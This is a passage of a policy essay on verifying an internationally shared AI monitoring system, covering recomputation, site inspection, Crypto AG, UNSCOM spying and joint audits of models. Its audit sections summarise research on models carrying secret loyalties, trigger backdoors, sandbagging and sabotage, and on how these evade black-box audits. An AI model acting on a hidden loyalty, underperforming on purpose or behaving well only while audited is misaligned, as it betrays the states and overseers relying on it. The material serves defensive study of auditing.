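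Karvonen and colleagues developed a statistical test for cases where exact repetition is impractical. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses random numbers to choose among likely ones. The tester uses the same random numbers, feeds the finished text to the approved model, and checks at each position which token that model would have chosen. In their experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the operator ran the approved model, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish it almost perfectly from a heavily compressed copy. The check takes less computing time than writing the text, because a model can often read finished text three to five times as fast as it writes. Anyone can already use the method on open-weight models, and the team tried it on several companies that host one of Meta's models.

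It worked less well when the two sides used different types of chip. For one model, the normal differences between chips partly hid a slight increase in the randomness setting. Recomputing on the same type of chip gives the members closer agreement, but they trust the same manufacturer twice. With a chip from another country they have to tolerate more noise, but two rival manufacturers are unlikely to have planted the same fault. Baker and colleagues mention comparing devices from different suppliers for this reason. I expect a different chip to be worth the trouble for the monitoring body, since a small image model produces a single score for each picture. Repeating the computation without any tampering might move that score from 0.910 to 0.911, and only pictures scoring very close to the limit of 0.5 would cross it.

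A mismatch can occur without cheating. If one in a thousand honest repeats falls outside the agreed tolerance and the body recomputes 2,000 pictures a day, the members will see about two false alarms daily. Baker and colleagues recommend escalating in steps, first asking for an explanation, then checking the suspicious area more closely, then allowing more intrusive inspection, and finally pausing the computers. An institution should be reluctant to take the last step, because if a single unexplained mismatch can stop the system, a state that wants it stopped only has to complain about one.

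In theory, each output could come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a stated model produced the output without revealing the model. This would make recomputation unnecessary, but such proofs are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small language model.

### The machine room

An attestation shows that a genuine chip is running the approved model, but the council's reports may come from a different machine. Inspectors therefore have to visit the site, where they can match the serial number in the attestation to the computer in the rack, trace its cables, seal the case and install cameras.

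Inspection is the most mature of the checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also classes inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The labour is a minor obstacle for a body with two racks at a single site, though it is a serious one for a treaty that covers hundreds of thousands of chips.

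Seals and cameras reveal tampering but do not prevent it. Ansari considers this the right standard and compares it with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals and cameras to detect the diversion of nuclear material. The members still have to trust the people who inspect the seals, and the host state has to let those people in, so the host-state agreement should guarantee them visas and access at short notice.

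Inspectors need to check the cables as carefully as the computers, because recomputation cannot reveal covert reading, such as secretly copying every picture, which doesn't change the results. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on every line into and out of a data centre and hashes all the traffic. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. The operator needs to know that the device sends the inspectors only hashes, so a passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends them.

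This design is appealing because the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed it for sites with 100,000 chips or more, so a small institution would need a much simpler version. The institution would still need guards or cameras, since the device monitors only the lines that pass through it.

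### Equipment that every side can trust

Arms control offers a precedent for sharing equipment among states that distrust one another. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, members flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty limited sensor resolution, to about 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras, and allowed only equipment that every member could buy.

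Before an aircraft entered service, experts from all the member states could examine it on the ground and in the air. They photographed targets of known size to confirm that the cameras met the limit. The country to be flown over could inspect the aircraft again before each flight, or insist on supplying its own aircraft. All members could obtain copies of the pictures. The monitoring body could borrow most of this by requiring one published design, a joint examination before use, and another inspection whenever the equipment changes.

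Joint certification was still subject to politics. In September 2018 the United States refused to approve a Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then reversed its position some days later. It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

A chip is also much harder to certify than a camera. Experts can test a camera by measuring the sharpness of a photograph, but no similar test will show what all 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 do. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. The manufacturer would have to disclose that design, and the inspectors would have to search it for hidden functions. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a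 highly capable adversary.

In the Trilateral Initiative, between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked out how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from dismantled weapons. The radiation from the container would have revealed details of weapon design that neither country could show to the inspectors. The solution was an information barrier. Detectors and a computer inside a shielded cabinet compared the measurements with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the inspectors saw only a green or a red light.

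The country that owned the plutonium feared that the cabinet would reveal more than the colour of the light, while the inspectors feared that the light would turn green whatever was inside. The specialists kept the electronics simple, tested them on unclassified material, and planned for the cabinet to shut down if anyone opened it. They built prototypes, but the IAEA never carried out routine inspections under the initiative. The work therefore shows that engineers can design such a device, but it offers much less evidence about whether governments will rely on one.

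An institution could put a similar barrier around recomputation. The International Criminal Court, for example, cannot hand witness statements to a dozen governments so that they can check its software. It could instead send the statements, the model and the recorded outputs into a room that the members guard together and that releases only the answer "match" or "mismatch". A hundred such answers carry at most a hundred bits, far too little to contain a witness file or a model's weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has proposed neutral data centres for such computations, which the parties would build and secure jointly. It adds that the parties would have to audit the hardware and software together for hidden backdoors.

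### What the treaty research offers an institution

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for AI treaties. Chips could report on their own work, separate devices could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use for comparison with the work the operator declares. The other three layers depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and anyone cheating would have to evade every layer in use.

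Baker and colleagues' framework is designed for activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. It has to establish that a state is running no forbidden work and has no secret data centre. An institution's members need to check a narrower rule, that the outputs come from the declared model. Baker and colleagues note that a rule of this kind needs only one part of their framework, the check that declarations of work are accurate. The monitoring body can skip the search for hidden data centres and the accounting for every hour of chip time.

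The system's small size also makes some layers less useful. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might still work for small systems, but that power sensors probably wouldn't, because measurement error would hide a small deviation. They have similar doubts about relying on staff to report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have noticed something wrong, whereas an institution may have three system administrators.

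Of the layers used to verify a treaty, national intelligence agencies are the least suited to a multinational monitoring body. In a treaty between great powers, each side's spies help to check that the other complies, and Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones for this. But if six members of the monitoring body relied on the seventh's spies, they would be depending on the kind of state that is best placed to capture the system. Its agents would also have a pretext for covertly reading the body's files.

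Scher and Thiergart list verification mechanisms for three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't training a large model, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model. The third goal is closest to what an international institution needs. For this, they suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip during both the evaluation and daily use, then checking that the code and weights match. They expect basic versions soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

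Most of the catalogue needs years of research, but Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Rival powers are reluctant to grant access to their data centres, but the members of an institution can require it in the rules before they buy any computers.

| Check | Readiness | Time that researchers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the site | Usable now (Scher and Thiergart; Ansari) | None |
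| Recomputing outputs of an open-weight model | Usable now for spot checks (Karvonen and colleagues) | None |
| Attestation in commercial model services | Technology exists, services don't offer it (Ansari) | 2 to 3 years |
| A signed certificate for every output | Needs research (Ansari) | 5 to 10 years |
| New chips that measure and limit their own use | Needs research (Ansari) | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |

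These estimates deserve some scepticism. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of add-on monitoring processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari's hardware survey still placed that family of devices in the research stage. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more widely about hardware that rival states could use to check each other. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible. Some surveys also leave out politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions.

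An institution needs only a few dozen chips, so it doesn't have to wait four years for a new type to spread around the world. But it is too small a customer to persuade a manufacturer to build a new type, so it will probably have to use whatever security features companies sell to banks and hospitals.

Those features may not be enough against the strongest states. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. An independent secretariat is in a better position because it wants the checks to succeed. But the finding applies fully if one state controls the secretariat's administrators or its hosting company.

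The monitoring body can adopt better chips later, but it has to log the system's inputs and outputs from the start. If it begins only after a member becomes suspicious, nobody will be able to recompute what the system did before then. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large language model. The logs give spies another target, so the body has to encrypt them and decide how long to keep them. A treaty dispute over a missile site may begin a year after the picture was taken, which is a good reason to keep the logs for longer than that.

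## Joint audits for hidden loyalties and national bias

The seven states of the monitoring body can use hashes and recomputation to confirm that they are running the approved model, but not that the model treats all seven alike. They have to audit the model to check that, and if only one state does the audit, the other six have to trust its result.

### National bias and secret loyalty

A model can favour a state without anybody intending it. A language model trained mostly on American news will probably describe a border dispute much as American newspapers do. A company may also favour a state openly, for instance by publishing rules on how its model must talk about an island that two countries claim. Customers can read such rules and choose another supplier.

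A secret loyalty is deliberate and not disclosed to operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses the term "principal" for the actor whose interests the model advances. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model's behaviour was intended. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended.

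Unplanned bias tends to affect many ordinary answers, so testers can find it with ordinary questions. For this reason Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider political bias the least worrying result of tampering with a model. They worry more about backdoors, in which a fixed signal such as a phrase triggers harmful behaviour. One of their examples is a military system that avoids targets with a particular visual marker. The monitoring body's image model could have the same flaw. It might detect every member's launchers equally often in tests, yet miss any launcher with a certain pattern painted on its roof.

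The most sophisticated secret loyalties would need no trigger, because the model would judge for itself when it could help its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that auditors would then have no fixed trigger to reconstruct. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this but might be in the near future. Models have improved a great deal since then.

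Actors other than the supplier state could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI projects pose a greater risk than government officials or foreign adversaries. An outsider can also tamper with a model without the company's knowledge. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a lone security researcher did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025.

### Crypto AG

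Nobody has yet caught a state putting a secret loyalty into an AI system, but two states did something similar with cipher machines for decades. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption equipment to more than 120 governments for diplomatic and military messages. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The BND left around 1993, and the CIA kept the company until about 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020, using a leaked CIA history.

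The company began weakening its machines well before the sale. In the 1950s its founder, Boris Hagelin, reached an understanding with the chief cryptologist of America's National Security Agency (NSA). The agency wrote alternative manuals for one machine, and customers who followed them unknowingly chose settings that its codebreakers could break. NATO members and close allies received the proper manuals. In 1957 the company also released two pocket devices that looked identical from the outside. It offered the stronger one to NATO members and friendly governments, and only the weaker one to others, including Arab states. When the machines became electronic, the NSA designed the encryption methods and built weaknesses into them.

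A buyer acting alone could check very little of this. It could encrypt a message on one machine and decrypt it on another, but a weakened machine would pass that test. It could not find out who owned the company, because a Liechtenstein law firm managed anonymous shares that hid the owners even from most of the company's managers. To find the weaknesses in the electronic machines, a buyer would have needed its own codebreakers and full details of the design. The weaknesses could be found, since some employees who knew nothing of the arrangement occasionally came across them.

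Two buyers with different political ties could have discovered more by comparing their manuals and pocket devices. A non-aligned state's manual gave different instructions from a NATO member's, and the devices contained different mechanisms. The comparison required no great mathematical skill, but it did require the NATO member's cooperation, and that state had little reason to help.

The operation continued despite suspicion. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages, which made several customers wonder about their equipment. In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen and questioned him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the operation. In 1994 Der Spiegel and Swiss journalists interviewed former employees and concluded that the machines had been rigged. The company called this pure invention and said that a Swiss federal investigation had found the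 accusations baseless. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry established in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the spying and benefited from it, so the supplier's home government would have been a poor auditor even though it was neutral.

### How often auditors find a hidden flaw

Researchers measure auditors' skill with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied the case closest to an international institution's concern. They gave three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 a loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of new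 conversations in which users expressed such views, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the first words of its answer. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model, at several levels of prior knowledge. Auditors never found the loyalty when they knew only that a model might have one, or when they also knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate was 17 percent, from direct questions to the middle-sized model, and several techniques still never worked.

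Thirty failures don't prove that a technique never works, since one that succeeds 2 percent of the time would fail all 30 attempts more often than not. But an auditor who needs hundreds of attempts also has to recognise the one that succeeded, and this proved difficult. Lamerton and Roger used an automated auditor called Petri, an AI agent that holds long probing conversations, and told it the politician and the condition. The loyal models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of Petri's audits. The smallest model without a loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits, because extreme questions can draw extreme answers from an ordinary model.

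Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was tainted, 5 of the 7 conversations it rated most concerning came from the tainted part. When about 3 percent was tainted, 1 of 3 did. These samples are very small, but an auditor may need only one good lead. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use training data that looks harmless.

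Access to a model's weights helps auditors less than one might expect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that they had trained it not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours each time. Using ordinary chat, it included the right one in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool that did not need the weights, which gave the model many different scraps of text to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

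Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did worse than that. They improved on ordinary chat for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average for the models with the most effective training against confession. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice in any conversation, so an auditor would probably find a subtle national preference less often than these averages suggest.

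The investigator, a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), often had good evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that the hard part is thinking of the right suspicion, since checking one is easy. A stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

Human auditors have done well when they could study both the weights and the training data. In a 2025 auditing game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, who argue for independent audits of the AI that the US government uses. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. Their success also depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings.

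An audit can also go badly wrong even when the auditors have good access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors received five models, two of which hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly on some tests. The auditors could examine the models' internal workings and had 160 person-hours, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

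This experiment is perhaps the most relevant to the monitoring body, because a detector that misses one state's launchers is also performing below its full ability. The auditors restored an underperforming model's full ability by training it on a single correct example of the test. The monitoring body could therefore train its model further on its own marked pictures, which might remove a hidden weakness without proving that one existed. Taylor and colleagues caution that the flaws in their models may have been easier to remove than real ones. The retraining would also have to include the right kind of picture, since training on other tasks did not work.

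Auditors are much better at finding misbehaviour that nobody has tried to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work. Using about 2,100 conversations from an automated auditor, the human classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured it.

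### Measuring national bias

Auditors can measure open bias much more easily than hidden loyalties, because they know what to ask. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested for comparison. The result is plausible, but an American agency chose the narratives and decided which were misleading. A Chinese agency could write an equally long list of American narratives and would probably get the opposite ranking. An institution with members on both sides would have to agree on the questions before it began testing.

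A model's national bias can depend on the language of the question as well as on the model's origin. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch collected questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. They found that a language model may assign the same islands to different countries depending on the language. A secretariat that audits its model only in English would miss this, though a member state whose officials use the model in another language might notice it.

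The members can avoid much of the argument over what is true by testing whether the model treats states equally. They write a report of a border incident, ask the model which state broke the treaty, then swap the two states' names and ask again. If the model blames the same state both times, it favours the other. The members also have to swap details such as towns and types of rifle, which can reveal which state the report originally described. Real history may justify some differences in the model's answers, for instance if one state has broken the same treaty before.

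The members can test an image model by comparing how often it misses each state's launchers. If it misses 10 percent of one state's and 15 percent of another's, they need roughly 700 pictures of each to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A small body may not have that many. Each member could contribute pictures of its own launchers, but that would show the others what to look for. The members could instead paste the same launcher into landscapes from all seven countries, which requires fewer pictures but is a weaker test of how the model handles real camouflage.

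None of these tests would reveal a backdoor that depends on an unusual signal. The test pictures would have to include the painted roof pattern to trigger it, and only the state that planned the backdoor knows what the pattern looks like.

### What several auditors add

If each of *n* independent auditors finds a flaw with probability *p*, at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used for spot checks on outputs. With five auditors who each have a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw, that probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

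| Each auditor's chance | 1 auditor | 3 auditors | 5 auditors | 7 auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 92% |

The auditors are independent only if they fail for different reasons. If all five use the same method, they will all miss any flaw it cannot detect, so their joint chance of detection stays near 30 percent. If three share a method and the other two each have their own, the five are equivalent to about three independent auditors, and the chance rises to 66 percent. A multinational audit in which every state runs Petri with its standard settings would look impressive but add very little to an audit by one state.

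Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much it helps to repeat an audit with copies of the same AI agent. One agent won the auditing game 13 percent of the time. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent, about what four fully independent agents would achieve. The copies helped because single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and different copies fixated on different ideas. But they all had the same training and tools, so they shared any blind spot.

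States differ from one another in more useful ways than copies of an agent do. Each of the seven has its own languages, disputes and suspects. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors made no progress with black-box techniques until they knew the principal. A state that has quarrelled with its neighbour for forty years will start by testing for loyalty to that neighbour, and it will know which river crossings and old incidents to ask about. The neighbour will do the same, so mutual distrust, usually a nuisance in an international body, helps the audit.

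The members also have to decide how many auditors must agree before they act. If each of five auditors independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that a majority finds it is only 16 percent. It makes more sense to let any auditor raise an alarm and require the others to reproduce the finding, which they can do because they all have the same model and can repeat the same test. This rule also limits what the capturing state can do if its own auditor sits on the panel. Even if that auditor reports finding nothing, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of the other four finds the flaw.

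Adding auditors raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a discovery. If five auditors each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest model, at least one of them will accuse it 41 percent of the time. A false accusation is a diplomatic incident when the suspected principal is a member state. Repeating the test rules out a chance result but doesn't show what a strange answer means. The auditors therefore also need to run the test on a model they have no reason to suspect, and with other states' names in place of the principal's. Lamerton and Roger ran both checks. In one comparison, prompts about the true principal produced the loyal behaviour 18 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four other politicians.

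Auditors should exchange their most suspicious examples as well as their scores. Averaging hid the evidence against two of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs, and the same could easily happen if five states each sent the council a one-page summary.

### Access and supplier secrecy

The experiments suggest that an institution should bargain hardest for the training data. Developers seldom publish everything they trained a model on, even when they publish its weights. But an institution that commissions a small image model can require the supplier to hand over every training picture and label. Its auditors could then look for a strange pattern that appears only on pictures labelled "no launcher".

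The supplier of a large language model will probably be as reluctant to hand over the training data as to put the weights in escrow, and the data may include material it has no right to share. The supplier could instead let auditors search the data and run tests in a guarded room on its premises, and take away only an agreed report. The auditors would have to trust that the supplier shows them all the data. They could ask for a hash of the whole training set at the time of training, which would at least stop the supplier from secretly removing embarrassing parts later.

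The supplier's own government may already have better access to the models than any outsider, but it also has a conflict of interest. Dillingham and colleagues describe this conflict within the United States, where the agencies that can evaluate the strongest models belong to the executive branch, which also controls the government contracts and export licences that the companies depend on. The executive branch has good reason to check models for loyalty to China but none to check them for loyalty to itself, and Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a separate evaluator. An international institution faces a wider version of the problem. Its other members should worry most about loyalty to the supplier state, and a certificate from that state gives them the least information about that loyalty.

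The other auditing states have interests too. Suppose an auditor finds that the image model overlooks launchers under a particular kind of netting. The auditor's government could report this to the council, or it could keep the flaw secret and use the netting to hide its own launchers. Access to the weights makes such flaws easier to find, because the auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to a picture will mislead the model.

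The members can reduce this danger by making auditors from different states work in mixed teams on the institution's computers, and by giving all members access to a record of every test. An auditor could still tell only their own state about a flaw. But if each of the other four auditors has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the same flaw, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them will. If the model is open-weight, any government can already study it on its own, so the joint audit adds little risk.

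### How tractable the problem is

Some researchers think that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than other kinds of hidden misbehaviour. The ICML paper argues that a secret loyalty's focus on a specific principal helps defenders. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee lists five advantages for defenders, including that there are few plausible principals, that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, and that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per principal.

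The short list of principals helps an international institution more than almost anyone else. The monitoring body could test for loyalty to its seven members and perhaps five outside powers. But auditors must also guess the conditions under which the loyalty appears. With 12 principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations for each combination, they would run 12,000. That is about six times as many as in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, so it is feasible. Lamerton and Roger nevertheless consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad list, and nobody can be sure that the right condition is among the 50.

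Comparing models from different companies is also promising, and an institution can continue to do it after deployment by checking the system's findings against separate analyses. Two companies' models might share a loyalty if the same government had influenced both, so the comparison is most useful when the suppliers come from rival states. But models from rival states will also have different ordinary national biases, so auditors will have to sort through many disagreements that have nothing to do with hidden loyalties.

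The history of Crypto AG suggests that detecting a hidden loyalty once may not be enough. Iran and several journalists had largely uncovered the company's loyalty by 1994, yet it stayed in business under its secret owner for over twenty years. Without proof they could check, many customers kept using it. Such a finding is easier to confirm for an AI model than for a cipher machine, because anyone with the same weights can repeat the test within minutes. But if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can quietly change the model before anyone else repeats the test.

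These experiments may overstate or understate how well a joint audit would work. The researchers planted the flaws in existing models over a short time, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that a government installs carefully. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own tests, and a better-funded attacker could probably fix that. The auditors were usually small teams or cheap AI agents, while seven governments could afford much better ones. Stronger models will make stronger auditors, but they may also be better at detecting an audit and behaving well until it ends, a problem that Treutlein and colleagues left for future work.

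How much a clean result should reassure the members therefore depends on the auditors' methods. Suppose the members think there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a secret loyalty. If five independent auditors, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting such a loyalty, find nothing, the members' estimate should fall to about 0.9 percent. If all five used the same method, it should fall only to about 3.6 percent. If they asked the model black-box questions without any idea of whom it might be loyal to, as in Lamerton and Roger's first tests, the estimate should stay close to 5 percent.

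## Shared raw data and parallel analysis of the system's findings

A model that passes every audit can still mislead the monitoring body's seven member states if one of them controls which pictures the model receives. One state may also read the results before the others do. Inspection bodies faced these problems long before they used AI, and they mainly respond by sending the raw data to every member and having people in several countries analyse the same evidence separately. The UN inspectorate for Iraq relied instead on a few governments, one of which used the inspectorate for spying.

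### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council set up UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments, which lent and paid most of its staff and supplied aerial photographs and much of its equipment.

Two eavesdropping operations ran through UNSCOM, but its leaders had approved only one. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, asked Israel for commercial radio scanners. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and recorded the coded radio traffic of the security units that were hiding weapons. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings too slowly to help on the day of an inspection, but the inspectors learned from them how Iraq concealed things.

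The United States took over this operation in March 1998. A Washington Post article from January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reports that automated receivers now sent the traffic by satellite to the NSA, the American agency that had weakened Crypto AG's cipher machines. The receivers monitored the frequencies that interested the NSA and skipped others. The NSA returned partial transcripts, whereas Israel had returned complete ones, and only Ekéus's Australian successor, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see them. American officials said that they passed on everything relevant to the weapons search. UNSCOM could not check this, and its staff grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged a visit to NSA headquarters to show them the raw material.

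The second operation used UNSCOM's camera system, which monitored Iraqi arms plants and laboratories and, from March 1996, sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops, most of which were unrelated to banned weapons. An American official told Gellman that Washington "did not want to rely on a multinational body" for its access. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA informed Duelfer but not UNSCOM's chairmen, Ekéus and Butler.

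Gellman relied on anonymous officials and classified documents, and Ekéus didn't believe the story. He said the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart, so they would have noticed anything odd. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained radio bursts from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad had also noticed encrypted transmissions. The US government admitted the first operation and argued that any intelligence beyond the weapons search was a windfall, since the same Iraqi units guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein. It would neither confirm nor deny the second operation. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Butler, Ekéus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it.

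Annan had no way to find out. On 6 January 1999 his spokesman said that the UN had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind", and that neither Annan nor his staff had access to classified American intelligence (United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999)). American officials confirmed the first operation the next day.

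The spying reports made it much harder to send inspectors back to Iraq, though they did not cause the inspections to end. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and the last inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged that the spying reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999), diplomats said that other UN disarmament work might suffer as well. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would leave, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that December. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

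The relay stations are the closest parallel to an AI system that one state supplies. They gave UNSCOM better pictures than before, and a test of the video would have found nothing wrong with it. The risk in the first operation was different. A state that alone holds the raw material can steer an inspectorate just by leaving things out, though nobody has shown that the NSA did this.

### Rules for intelligence from member states

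In March 1999, a UN panel of twenty experts proposed reforms in a report that Amorim (1999) sent with his *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established*. Duelfer was on the panel, and most of its members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The panel recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. It also recommended that inspectors buy their own monitoring equipment, do more laboratory analysis in-house, and draw their own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures.

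The new body, UNMOVIC, adopted much of this in its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000). Governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to one small office. The official in charge judged whether each item was credible and useful, and shared sensitive items only with people whom the chairman had named. The office could ask a government to clarify a report, or tell it what kind of information would help, but could not give inspection results in return. UNMOVIC also planned for the UN to employ most of its staff. Its chairman, Hans Blix, told governments that they could expect it to protect their sources but not to trade information with them (Blix, 2002).

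One-way flow limits covert reading, but a government can still steer inspectors by choosing which tips to send. Inspectors who receive twenty good tips about one site and none about another will probably visit the first. Relying on a single office is also risky, because if a government wins over the official who runs it, nobody else sees what that official has discarded.

The IAEA has had to deal with false intelligence. Its statute invites members to supply information they think would be helpful. Its analysts compare this with the state's own declarations, inspectors' measurements, satellite pictures and public sources, and the director general reports the findings to a board of 35 states. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency letters about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared them with genuine correspondence, consulted outside experts, and told the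 Security Council that March that the letters were not authentic.

The accused state may be unable to make the same check. In 2008 the agency asked Iran about alleged work on a nuclear warhead, but it could not give Iran copies of some of the documents, because the governments that supplied them had only shown them to the agency. Iran said these documents were forgeries. An AI system would make this problem worse if it combined secret tips and satellite pictures into a single score, because nobody outside could tell how much the tips had contributed.

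Rules on intelligence also do not stop governments from stealing an institution's data. Der Spiegel reported in 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences the previous summer. A UN secretary-general's report on Western Sahara stated that Morocco was intercepting the communications of the peacekeeping mission there. An institution should therefore assume that some members already read some of its data. If the other members have no access, the spying member gains an advantage over them as well as over the institution.

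### Raw data for every member

The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) removes most of that advantage by giving all members the same data. The treaty, which bans nuclear explosions, isn't yet in force because nine of the states that must ratify it haven't done so, but the monitoring network already operates. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). They record ground shaking, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

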